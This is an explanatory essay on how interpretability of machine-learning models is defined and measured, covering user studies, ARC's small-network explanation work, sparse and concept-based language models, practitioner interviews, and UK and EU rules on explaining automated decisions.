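Confidence is a poor substitute for the other measures, but it is somewhat informative. Among the surveyed data scientists, those who felt surer that they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately (correlation 0.49). Their confidence that the model itself was reasonable did not correlate as strongly with accuracy. People may be better at judging whether they can read a chart than whether they should believe it.

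In the first apartment experiment, participants trusted the visible two-feature model slightly more than the hidden eight-feature one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. In the second experiment, the difference in trust was too small to be significant.

Seeing the model's weights did not lead to better estimates either. On ordinary apartments, people who had a model were more accurate than people who had none, but on average less accurate than the model on its own. Among people who had a model, those who saw two weights were not clearly more accurate than those who saw none, and those who saw eight were the least accurate.

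The results were different for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model also overpriced. People without a model made the best estimates, and people who saw the weights did worse than those who didn't. If the aim is accurate prices, these experiments support giving people a model and warning them about unusual cases, but they give little reason to show the weights as well.

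That conclusion is about one kind of model and one kind of decision, and the participants lost nothing if they were wrong. A loan officer who has to defend each refusal might study the weights more carefully than they did.

### How far the evidence reaches

The experiments mostly show that adding parts makes a model slower or harder to work through. But they tested only small models, with up to ten rules, eight weights or five inputs. They provide evidence about the difference between two weights and eight, but no direct evidence about the difference between 20 and 200, where people who accept a size limit are more likely to disagree.

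Lage and colleagues, however, cite several earlier studies in which people found larger models easier to understand. In one, on a recommendation system, more complete explanations helped people form an accurate picture of how the system worked. Lage and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson as evidence that larger models can be more interpretable, while Bell and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that understanding declines with complexity. Both effects may be real, because a model can be too short to include the information people want.

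The best model type for people depended on the task. They were best at working out a model's output with a tree. When they had to name the most important feature, they did far better with a linear regression, whose weights they could compare, and worst with a tree. These results resemble those from complexity theory, where Barceló and colleagues could not rank trees and linear classifiers because each was better for some questions.

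## Whether neural networks can count as interpretable

Most people who tried to work through a small neural network by hand got at least one answer wrong, but they had no special training and only a worksheet. Specialists have spent far longer on networks not much bigger. If being small were enough to make a network interpretable, the specialists should have succeeded.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that looks for ways to check whether advanced AI systems are safe. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC's researchers believe they more or less understand a network with 32 parameters, but after substantial work on one with 432 parameters, they could explain only part of it.

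That network is small by most standards. Its parameters would fit on a page, and one prediction takes at most 2,880 multiplications. Someone who spent five seconds on each multiplication could work out a prediction by hand in four hours.

### Deducing accuracy from the weights

For ARC, explaining a trained network means producing a mechanistic estimate of its performance, a number deduced from the network's structure rather than measured by running it on examples.

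The 25-condition loan rule allows a simple deduction of this kind. Suppose applicants have a 50% chance of meeting each condition, independently. Swapping every yes and no turns an applicant with 13 or more yeses into one with 12 or fewer, and vice versa, so the two groups are equally likely. We can therefore conclude, without testing any applicants, that the bank approves exactly half of them.

ARC judges an estimate partly by comparing it with random sampling. For example, one can estimate a network's accuracy by running it on 10,000 random inputs and counting the correct answers. If the true accuracy is about 95%, this estimate will typically be off by 0.2 percentage points. A good mechanistic estimate should be at least as close with the same amount of computation.

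ARC's stricter test, surprise accounting, measures surprise in bits. Correctly calling a coin toss is one bit of surprise, and a one-in-1,024 coincidence is ten. The total is the surprise of the facts that the explanation relies on, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy given the explanation. ARC counts a network as fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network, which is roughly how far training had to narrow down the possible weights.

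This test rules out explanations that only list successes. Suppose a network picks the smaller of two numbers, and someone explains its accuracy by listing 1,000 pairs it got right. Random guessing would get each pair right half the time, so getting all of them right amounts to 1,000 bits of surprise. If the network has ten 32-bit weights, training can't have put in more than 320 bits, so the list fails the test.

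### Ten parameters and 40 bits

ARC's three main examples are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and update the same hidden neurons after each. Their task is to give the position of the second-largest number. ARC also used what it learned to build a better network by hand for each sequence length.

| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built network |
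|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | 100% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% |

With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. In ARC's hand-built version, the two neurons start at zero. When a number x arrives, their values p and q become

p ← ReLU(x − p + q) and q ← ReLU(p − q − x),

both computed from the old values. At the end, the network outputs p − q for the first position and q − p for the second, and the larger output wins. If the numbers are 3 and 1, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number, then 0 and 2 after the second. The outputs are −2 and 2, so the network correctly picks the second position. For any two numbers, the outputs are the second minus the first and the first minus the second, so all the network does is subtract.

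The trained network does this a little unevenly. The difference between its outputs is always

a × (first number) − b × (second number),

where a and b are positive but take different values in six regions of the possible inputs. In four regions, a and b differ in a direction that can only favor the right answer. In the other two they are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost the same. From this, ARC deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to do as well.

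ARC's explanation relies on 14 bits of facts about the signs and sizes of the weights, and 4 bits about which of a and b is larger in four of the regions. In each of the other two regions, a and b are nearly equal, which adds 11 bits per region, for a total of 40. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimization, because training probably had to make a and b nearly equal. This is a reasonable guess, but ARC did not measure the optimization separately, so even its clearest case of full understanding depends partly on judgment.

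The explanation also works through the regions more or less one by one. ARC accepts this for ten parameters but not for much deeper networks, where the number of regions grows exponentially. For the 32-parameter network, ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. Their estimate roughly matched sampling, and they think they more or less fully understand the network, though they are less sure in this case.

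### What ARC could explain about the 432-parameter network

With 16 neurons and ten numbers, checking regions is no longer feasible. ARC looked instead for neurons with a recognizable function and found five. Two of them add up to roughly the largest number seen so far. The other three compare the latest number with a maximum, and two of these leave one earlier number out of that maximum.

For this task, it is useful to take the maximum of the sequence with one number left out. The maximum falls only when the largest number is left out, and it then equals the second-largest. In the sequence 5, 9, 7, leaving out the 5 or the 7 still gives 9, but leaving out the 9 gives 7. ARC's hand-built network uses 22 neurons to compute all ten of these maximums.

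However, the trained network has only 16 neurons, and ARC could not match 11 of them to neurons in the hand-built one. Most of those 11 have dense connections. ARC also left out the errors in its approximations, which grow as the neurons get more complicated. Its researchers know a good way to do the task and can see parts of it in the network, but they can't deduce the 95.3% from the weights. They would regard an estimate that matched sampling as a major breakthrough.

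One reader, Keane, answered the challenge with a partial account of how the network works. The network's internal state follows a spiral as it reads the sequence, and the output weights turn the angle of the spiral into a position. A correction about a quarter of the size indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Removing almost any neuron badly hurts accuracy, so an explanation can leave out very few of them.

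Keane also found that the network is always right when every number except the largest two is set to zero, so its mistakes seem to come from interference by the other eight numbers. Keane's formula for the final state contains only the largest two, so it can't account for the 4.7% of cases that the network gets wrong. The formula also needs a different set of coefficients for each of the 90 pairs of positions. The account helps explain how the network usually succeeds, but Keane described it as lengthy and said there was more to understand.

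### Random networks with 327,680 weights

ARC has since made progress on a different kind of network, one with random weights. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, estimates the average output of these networks without running them. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, which have 327,680 weights, the best methods beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets. In some cases they needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did.

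These networks have over 700 times as many weights as the one ARC failed to understand. They are easier to understand because each neuron in a wide random network adds up many unrelated contributions, so its values closely follow a bell curve. ARC's method starts from bell curves and tracks the simplest departures from them. Training can make more complicated departures important, and the method can't identify which ones to track. How hard a network is to understand in ARC's sense therefore depends more on what it has learned than on its size.

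In June 2026 ARC launched a contest to improve these methods, and wrote that good estimates for trained networks were still "challenging, even for tiny models". ARC's long-term aim is to find out whether an AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Sampling can easily miss such a situation, just as a million random applications would probably miss one secretly altered row in the loan model.

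That aim justifies a demanding test, but the test doesn't require anyone to understand the result. A program could deduce a network's accuracy through millions of steps that nobody could follow. ARC accepts this and says "interpretability" may not be the best word for its approach.

### Language models with most weights set to zero

If some networks are hard to understand because of how training arranges them, developers can try to train them differently. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. Their sparsest models keep about one weight in 1,000. Each neuron has few connections, which makes it easier to see where one piece of the network ends. Merry and colleagues could not see this in their dense network of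 37 nodes.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two ways to continue some code. For each task they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of parts that can do the task when every other part is frozen at its average value. They required enough accuracy that a circuit typically gave the correct choice a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

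One task is to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end. When the researchers removed only the few nodes in their circuits, performance on the tasks fell sharply.

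Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and the model closes two if the average is high enough. Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens averages 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 20 tokens with no more opening brackets, the average falls to 0.1 and the model closes only one.

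The researchers predicted this mistake from the circuit and then found it in the full model. They could also make the model close one bracket too many by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Long lists caused the first mistake in dense models of similar ability too. Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs is much better evidence of understanding than a plausible diagram, and few of the other explanations in this debate have passed such a test.

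But Gao and colleagues traced only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They were less certain about the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. The parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, only 9 of which matter for the quotation task, and the main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections. Explaining what a neuron does in one task may therefore leave out most of what it does in others.

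Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce frontier models. They think capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description fits. Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Gao's online summary, asked how the method could scale to the circuits behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably need far more than a couple of neurons.

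### Circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit can do a task differently from the model it came from. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again mostly had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked readable. Drori then searched for a circuit for the nonsense task of predicting "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% right, although the model had no reason to have learned that rule.

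In a more realistic test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that named one male and one female. In those sentences, the correct pronoun matches the gender of the first name and is always the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model still chose correctly 81% of the time. Many of the circuits got nearly all of these sentences wrong, so they must have been choosing the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender.

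Drori blames how the circuits were found, not sparse training. He also set removed parts to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their average values, which may give more faithful circuits. His criticism weakens the bracket result less, because OpenAI confirmed its prediction on the whole model. But it counts against using small circuits alone as a measure of interpretability, and Gao and colleagues agree that their measure doesn't fully capture what people mean by the word.

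In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided choosing tasks. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where in ordinary text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. For example, one weight affects the model's predictions when the current word is "import" or "from".

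To pass, a rule has to work on new text. Suppose removing a weight raises the model's error by 100 units. Putting the weight back only where the rule applies must undo at least 75 of those units, and putting it back only where the rule doesn't apply must undo at most 25. The rule also can't apply to more than half of the text, since a rule that covered everything would be useless.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
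|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, although about 85% of the working weights in the best model still have no reliable rule. Some of them may have a role that can't be written as a test on a few neighboring words, the only kind of rule allowed. The rules also describe when a weight matters, not what it computes, so even a rule for every weight would not fully explain the model.

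### A language model built around 33,000 concepts

Another approach leaves most of the network as it is and makes its last step readable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Their largest model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters.

Under one definition, a model is inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions. The conditions concern attributions, which credit an output to words in the input or to concepts inside the model.

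- Nativeness: the things that receive credit take part in computing the output.
- Agreement: the attribution predicts what will happen if someone changes them. The gap between the predicted and actual change in the output must be at most a set tolerance.
- Validity: the changes are of a kind the model met in training.
- Interpretation: each concept's description is accurate.
- Coverage: the concepts account for at least a set share of the output, and the model reports the rest.

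The validity condition addresses a common problem with testing whether a word mattered by removing it. Most language models were never trained on text with gaps, so their output when a word is removed may mean little. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in masked words, so its training text did have missing words.

To get concepts, the developers had language models tag 44 million passages, then grouped the tags into about 33,700 concepts, such as "machine learning". A separate program labeled the training text with them. In Steerling-8B, a module between the main network and the output splits the network's internal state into three parts, so the score of each possible next word is

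score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

Suppose the word "goal" gets 3 points from a concept named "sports", 1.5 from concepts the model learned without labels, and 0.5 from the remainder. If someone deletes "sports" in this module, the score must fall from 5 to 2. The same design lets users turn a concept up or down to change what the model writes.

Because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, the three parts always add up exactly, however bad the concepts are. Madsen and colleagues recognize that a large remainder would make the sum exact but useless, and they train the model to keep the remainder small. In Steerling-8B, the concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions, but that figure includes the unnamed concepts. In the "goal" example, the equivalent figure would be 90%, although named concepts supply only 60%.

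The concept labels did fairly well in tests. Nine people looked at lists of words typical of 100 concepts and recognized a clear concept in 55% of their answers. In a blind comparison, people rated the project's labels at 3.98 out of 5 and labels written by other people at 3.50. This study did not test what the trained model does with the labels. To test that, the developers had a language model compare each concept's label with the words the concept most promotes in Steerling-8B, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

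### What interpretability costs in performance

Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing in training. That comparison can't separate the effect of the concept module from the effect of less training. Madsen and colleagues therefore also trained smaller models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computing. They report that the module lowers performance by a small amount that stays fixed as scale increases.

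Their measures of interpretability improved as the models grew. For example, larger models detected the labeled concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. None of these measures tested whether people understood the larger models better.

Barbiero and colleagues report an even better result for language models built on their Standard Interpretable Model, which derives its requirements from premises about the user. These models performed as well as equivalent opaque ones, and Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". Comparing equivalent models is fairer than comparing Steerling-8B with models that had more training. But these models are interpretable to a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts, and it doesn't follow that anyone could explain how the models compute those concepts.

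Barbiero and colleagues add that building the requirements into a model's structure, instead of penalizing violations during training, guarantees that the model meets them even on inputs unlike its training data.

### Whether naming the concepts is enough

A critic can object that only the last step of Steerling-8B is interpretable. The concept module contains about 4% of the parameters. The rest of the network determines how strongly "sports" is active, and nobody has described how. Gao and colleagues make a similar complaint about methods that explain dense models through learned features, which they say hide complex computations that people only partly understand. ARC thinks researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding very complex models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones.

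The undescribed part can also make a concept's name misleading. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Its number would still correctly predict the effect of turning it down, but someone checking the list of concepts for signs of discrimination would see only "sports".

Madsen and colleagues write that inherent interpretability is a guarantee for particular questions and "does not mean total mechanistic transparency." They argue that users want to know which words and ideas led to an output and how to change it, and that ordinary models don't allow reliable answers. For instance, researchers often train a small classifier to read a concept from a model's internal state, but the model may contain that information without using it. In Steerling-8B, by contrast, a concept that receives credit for an output did contribute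 to it.

This is a good answer for someone who wants to correct one output or keep a model off a topic. It is less helpful to an auditor, because the attributions explain outputs one at a time. The auditor can't yet use ARC's methods instead, because they don't work on a trained network with 432 parameters.

The two sides would accept different things as success:

| Standard | What would count as success |
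|---|---|
| ARC, sampling test | an estimate deduced from the weights that is at least as accurate as sampling for the same computing |
| ARC, surprise accounting | an estimate with no more bits of surprise than the bits of optimization behind the network |
| Gao and colleagues | a small circuit of understandable parts that is both necessary and sufficient for a task |
| Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim | for each weight, a short rule that predicts when it matters in new text |
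| Madsen and colleagues | accurately named concepts that help to compute the output, predict the effect of changes and cover enough of it |
| Barbiero and colleagues | a model that shares the user's concepts, depends on nothing else and combines them in ways the user can handle |

A network can meet one of these standards and fail another. ARC can estimate the average output of a wide random network better than sampling can, yet the network contains no concepts to name. Steerling-8B has thousands of named concepts, but nobody can deduce its accuracy from its weights. The 25-condition points score does well by both standards, since its inputs have names, each point has a known effect, and we can deduce the share of applicants it approves with a short argument.

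## Why practitioners and regulators place the line differently

Few models meet every standard as well as that points score does. The table below applies the six tests to a points score with five yes/no features, a regression with 10,000 yes/no features whose total a bank compares with a cutoff, the tree for the 25-condition loan rule, ARC's two networks, and Steerling-8B, the language model built around named concepts.

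| Model | Type | Size | Rows in a full table | What people can describe | Finding a smallest sufficient reason | Who can follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points score | passes | 6 numbers | 32 | the whole model | easy | anyone who knows the five features |
| Regression | passes | 10,001 numbers | about 10³⁰¹⁰ | every coefficient | easy | an analyst checking one weight |
| Decision tree | passes | 10,400,600 leaves | 33,554,432 | every path | hard | an applicant following one path |
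| 10-parameter network | fails | 10 numbers | about 10¹⁹ | the whole model | hardest | the researchers who studied it |
| 432-parameter network | fails | 432 numbers | about 10⁹⁶ | 5 of 16 neurons | hardest | nobody yet |
| Steerling-8B | fails | 8 billion numbers | about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ | the last step | hardest | a user who wants to change an output |

The row counts assume that ARC's networks take 32-bit numbers as input and that the language model takes 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The ratings in the column on sufficient reasons apply to whole families, so they are a poor guide to the 10-parameter network.

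No two of the first five tests rank these models in the same order, as comparing the regression with three of the other models shows. Each cell in the table names the model that does better.

| Regression compared with | Type | Size | Enumeration | Scope | Cost of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-parameter network | regression | network | network | network | regression |
| 432-parameter network | regression | network | network | regression | regression |
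| Decision tree | tie | regression | tree | tie | regression |

All five columns are different. Scope is a tie because people can describe every coefficient and every path but can say little that is useful about how they combine. The last column also depends on the query, since trees are better for counting completions.

Under the audience test, the ranking of models depends on what the user wants to do. Steerling-8B suits someone who wants to keep a model from discussing a topic, while the 10-parameter network suits someone who wants to deduce an error rate.

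### Three things people disagree about

Some disagreements are about where to set the limit on a scale that both sides accept. Honegger and Billa et al. both count leaves, but Honegger's example of a simulatable tree has four, while Billa et al. allow up to 64. Evidence could settle much of this. Suppose tests showed that loan officers predict a tree's decisions correctly 95% of the time with four leaves, 90% with 16 and 70% with 64. People who require 90% accuracy could then agree on a limit of about 16 leaves. Someone who accepts 70% would still disagree with them, but only about how much error to tolerate.

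Other disagreements are about which scale to use, such as leaves or the rows of a full table. Evidence can help if people share a goal. If everyone wants auditors to find hidden errors, researchers can plant errors in several kinds of model and see which errors auditors catch. But if one person wants applicants to be able to contest decisions and another wants a guarantee against rare failures, they need different scales, and no experiment will show that either is wrong.

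Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that inventing more methods will lead researchers to agree. They acknowledge that deep learning advanced before anyone had a good theory of it. But deep learning researchers could see predictive performance improving on shared benchmarks, and research on explaining models has no equally clear signal of progress.

People can also disagree about whose understanding counts. An experiment can test whether patients understand a heart score, but whether they need to understand it depends on what the hospital owes them, which legislators or courts often have to decide.

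### Builders, breakers and consumers

Within a single company, people in different jobs may want different things from the same model. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 people at 20 companies, eight of them in banking, finance or healthcare. They distinguish three roles, though one person can have several:

- Model builders design, train and test models.
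- Model breakers look for faults using their knowledge of the subject, the product or the law. They include doctors, business analysts, product managers and auditors.
- Model consumers use the outputs, as a doctor or a bank's sales representative does.

Builders wanted to compare versions of a model and find the unusual cases where it failed. Auditors wanted to know that the model was legal. In heavily regulated industries, some builders worked with auditors on a "white paper" that explained each feature and why using it didn't risk breaking the law. Sales representatives at one bank wanted to know how to turn a refused loan into an approved one.

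A model can be simple enough for its builder and still leave out what its users need. One data scientist in healthcare learned that doctors had no use for a ranking of 200 features, or for a list of the top ten if they couldn't act on those features. The doctors wanted the prediction to come with the five things they always look at.

Whether people consider a model interpretable can also depend on the stage of a project. Before a model exists, builders ask experts which features make sense. One participant called this the first step toward an interpretable model. While building the model, they examine individual cases, features and alternative models. One participant found LIME "highly volatile" because its explanations changed with the random seed.

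After a model is released, a problem may come from outside it. One participant described trying to work out whether a fault came from the model or the software around it, after a colleague had told them to reuse the parameters from last time. Someone who fully understands a points-based score can still be wrong about what a bank's system will do if the software gives the model out-of-date incomes.

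Trust between colleagues could also lead a company to accept more types of model, even though the models were no easier to understand. A participant in banking said it took time to win over the legal, compliance and audit teams. Once those teams trusted the work, the participant's team had more freedom to choose which types of model to use.

One team promised users that a higher grade average or law school admission test score would never count against an applicant. The participant who led the work said that, after this single guarantee, users trusted the model more and felt that they understood it better. The guarantee is a monotonicity constraint of the kind Rudin and colleagues describe.

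Hong and colleagues conclude that people in an organization negotiate interpretability with one another, and that it isn't simply a property of a model. This convincingly describes how companies decide whether a model is interpretable, but a team can agree that it understands a model and be mistaken, like the data scientists who explained away the jump at age 38. Most of what the study reports about auditors and users is second-hand, because 17 of the 22 participants were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, whom the researchers found through acquaintances and referrals.

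### Different fields, opposite definitions

In later interviews, specialists disagreed about the vocabulary. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) spoke to 15 people in industry and universities who work on explaining language software. Seven used "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. Ten associated interpretability with understanding a model's inner workings, and ten associated explainability with the reasons for an output, regardless of how the model works internally. People in industry used the terms more consistently than academics did.

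Two reviews for different readers define "interpretability" and "explainability" in nearly opposite ways. Gambhir and colleagues, writing for physicists, use "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting it to what scientists already know. Broniatowski, writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "explanation" for an account of the mechanism and "interpretation" for what an output means to the person who has to act on it. In his example of a car's "check engine" light, the explanation is that the car detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should see a mechanic.

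A physicist and a psychologist could therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether to call it interpretable. Shared definitions would remove such disagreements without any new evidence, but they are rare. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explaining models from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve, while 77% proposed a new method. The language model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of the 25 they checked.

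People's reasons for wanting explanations also seem to vary with their field. In the interviews by Hong and colleagues, a very large proportion of participants named legal compliance as a main reason. When Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, only three named compliance as a goal, while 20 wanted to understand patterns in data and 18 wanted to debug a model. The questions differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but banks and hospitals face more regulation than most research groups.

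Convenience and popularity also affect the choice of method. In the survey, 18 people had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and only 10 because of rigorous research. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation.

Even so, 26 of the 34 found the methods at least moderately helpful, while 11 of the 15 people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed said their methods were not sufficient for their goals. Both can be true, since a tool can help with debugging without being good enough to justify a decision to a client. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may also have attracted people who had found explanations useful.

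### An insurance checklist

One way to reduce disagreement within a field is to write down what a model must do. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, start from the definition by Rudin and colleagues, in which each domain chooses its own constraints. They argue that if experts fix the list in advance and a model counts as interpretable only if it meets every item, people will have less room to disagree. Their list for insurance prices has six requirements:

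- The model shows exactly how each factor, such as a driver's age, affects the output.
- It shows which factors interact and how.
- It can rank the factors by importance.
- It includes only factors that matter.
- It respects known directions, so that a worse claims record doesn't lower the price.
- Its output changes smoothly where it should.

Nobody has to understand every parameter, so Laub and colleagues build an additive model with pair terms (a GA²M) in which a separate small neural network produces each curve and heat map. They rank the factors by how much each curve varies across the data.

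They encourage smoothness with a penalty on sudden changes of slope. For three neighboring ages, the penalty is proportional to

|s(a + 1) − 2s(a) + s(a − 1)|,

where s(a) is what age a contributes. If the contributions at 40, 41 and 42 are 10, 12 and 14, the result is |14 − 24 + 10| = 0. If they are 10, 16 and 12, it is |12 − 32 + 10| = 10. A customer who paid more at 41 than at either 40 or 42 might reasonably ask why, and an actuary would struggle to answer.

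When the direction of an effect is known, Laub and colleagues enforce it with a constraint instead of a penalty. They store the curve's values at a series of points, require each value to be at least as high as the one before, and draw straight lines between them, so the finished curve can't slope the wrong way.

This checklist draws the line in an unusual place. On a strict reading, a small decision tree that tests age fails the smoothness requirement because its output jumps at each cutoff, while a model made of neural networks passes all six requirements. Yet Laub and colleagues mention standard decision trees among the models that actuaries widely accept as interpretable. The smoothness requirement may really be about what makes a price defensible. They describe smoothness and monotonicity as practical requirements, and say the first three items made the traditional models acceptable.

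Agreeing on a checklist also doesn't settle every cutoff. Laub and colleagues rely on judgment about the data, the subject and the user's preferences to decide how many factors and pairs to keep. Two insurers could follow the same checklist, and one could keep 8 factors while the other keeps 40.

### Access and documentation in physics

Physicists are concerned instead with whether other scientists can check the work. Gambhir and colleagues argue that fully understanding a model's structure also depends on whether people can run the model, whether its code and parameters are public, whether its training is documented, and whether someone could train it again. In their view, a model that nobody can access is not interpretable, however simple its mechanism is.

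By this standard, a bank's secret five-feature points score fails. ARC's 432-parameter network does better because ARC has published it, even though nobody can fully explain it. This priority is reasonable in science, where other people have to be able to find mistakes. But the standard treats secrecy and lack of understanding as one problem, when they need different remedies. The bank could fix the secrecy by publishing a few numbers, while publishing ARC's network has not been enough to make it understood.

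Gambhir and colleagues also rank common types of model from most to least interpretable. Formulas with few parameters come first, followed by simpler machine-learning models, including ensembles of decision trees, which are "somewhat interpretable". Deep neural networks come next, and proprietary models come last. They warn that the ranking is subjective, because the person who builds or uses a model decides what they can interpret.

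Scientists don't think every task needs the same degree of interpretability. If physicists already have a trusted but slow simulation, a neural network that reproduces its results faster can be opaque, as long as they check where it is accurate. The same network would be much less acceptable as evidence for a new law of nature.

### How UK guidance rates algorithms

Regulators have to advise organizations whose staff may never have read any of this research. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees data protection, wrote guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. They published it in May 2020, according to Hackston (2021), in *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI'*, guidance. An annex rates common types of algorithm, and the main ratings in ICO's *Annexe 2* are these:

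| Interpretability | Type of algorithm |
|---|---|
| Optimal | sparse points scores |
| High, or among the highest | linear regression, small decision trees, rule lists, naive Bayes |
| Good | logistic regression, GAMs |
| Low | support vector machines, which separate classes with a boundary in a space of many dimensions |
| Very low | neural networks, random forests |

The ICO rates models by type but qualifies the ratings by size. Linear regression can become less interpretable as features are added, trees rate highly only if developers keep them "manageably small", and rule lists get harder to understand as they grow. The ICO gives no numbers, so the bank couldn't use the table to tell whether a tree with 64 leaves is small enough.

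Different fields rate the interpretability of random forests differently. The ICO warns that they may be very hard to interpret, because a forest can contain thousands of trees, each with hundreds or thousands of nodes. But Gambhir and colleagues put ensembles of trees on the more interpretable side of their ranking. A physicist may be comparing a forest with a deep network, while the ICO is thinking about someone who has to justify a decision to a member of the public.

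Some of the ICO's reasons for its ratings don't hold for every model in a family. The ICO attributes the low rating of neural networks to their extreme nonlinearity and large number of inputs, but ARC's 10-parameter network has two inputs and does little more than subtract one from the other. The ICO also rates two penalized forms of regression, the lasso and ridge, as highly interpretable because they make models sparser. That is true of the lasso, but ridge regression normally shrinks weights without setting any of them to zero.

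These faults matter less in advice than they would in a law. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Part 2* explains that the guidance sets out good practice and is not a statutory code. The guidance doesn't ban the model types it rates low. For neural networks, the ICO recommends adding separate explanation tools where appropriate.

### Why a formula may not be an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, approached the problem from the customer's side. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because her credit was supposedly bad. Dun & Bradstreet, which had assessed her credit, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but the information it gave her suggested that her credit was good.

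EU data protection law entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A court in Vienna asked an expert what that meant in practice. The expert's list included the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

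The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, and the complexity of the calculation did not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

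This ruling sets a standard for explanations, not for models. A bank that used the 10,000-coefficient regression could not meet it by handing over the coefficients, even though most people call that type of model interpretable. A bank with an opaque model might meet it by accurately reporting what would have changed the decision.

The ruling's meaning for very simple models is less clear. The judgment refers to a "complex" formula, while the CJEU press release refers to the mere communication of an algorithm. A five-feature points score printed on a card might be both the formula and a good explanation of it, at least for customers who know what the features mean.

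The expert and the judges also had different aims. The expert wanted the customer to be able to verify the score, which requires the formula, while the judges wanted her to understand the decision well enough to contest it, which may not require the formula. Their ruling on trade secrets leaves room for both aims. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An authority with technical staff can then check a formula that would mean little to the customer.

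The United States has a comparable rule for credit. As Broniatowski describes it, a lender that refuses an application must disclose the principal reasons and accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. This rule also concerns what the lender tells the applicant and doesn't require a particular type of model.

### Articles 13 and 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for models as well as explanations, but only for uses it classifies as high-risk. Annex III, one list of these uses, covers areas such as education and employment and includes assessing people's creditworthiness.

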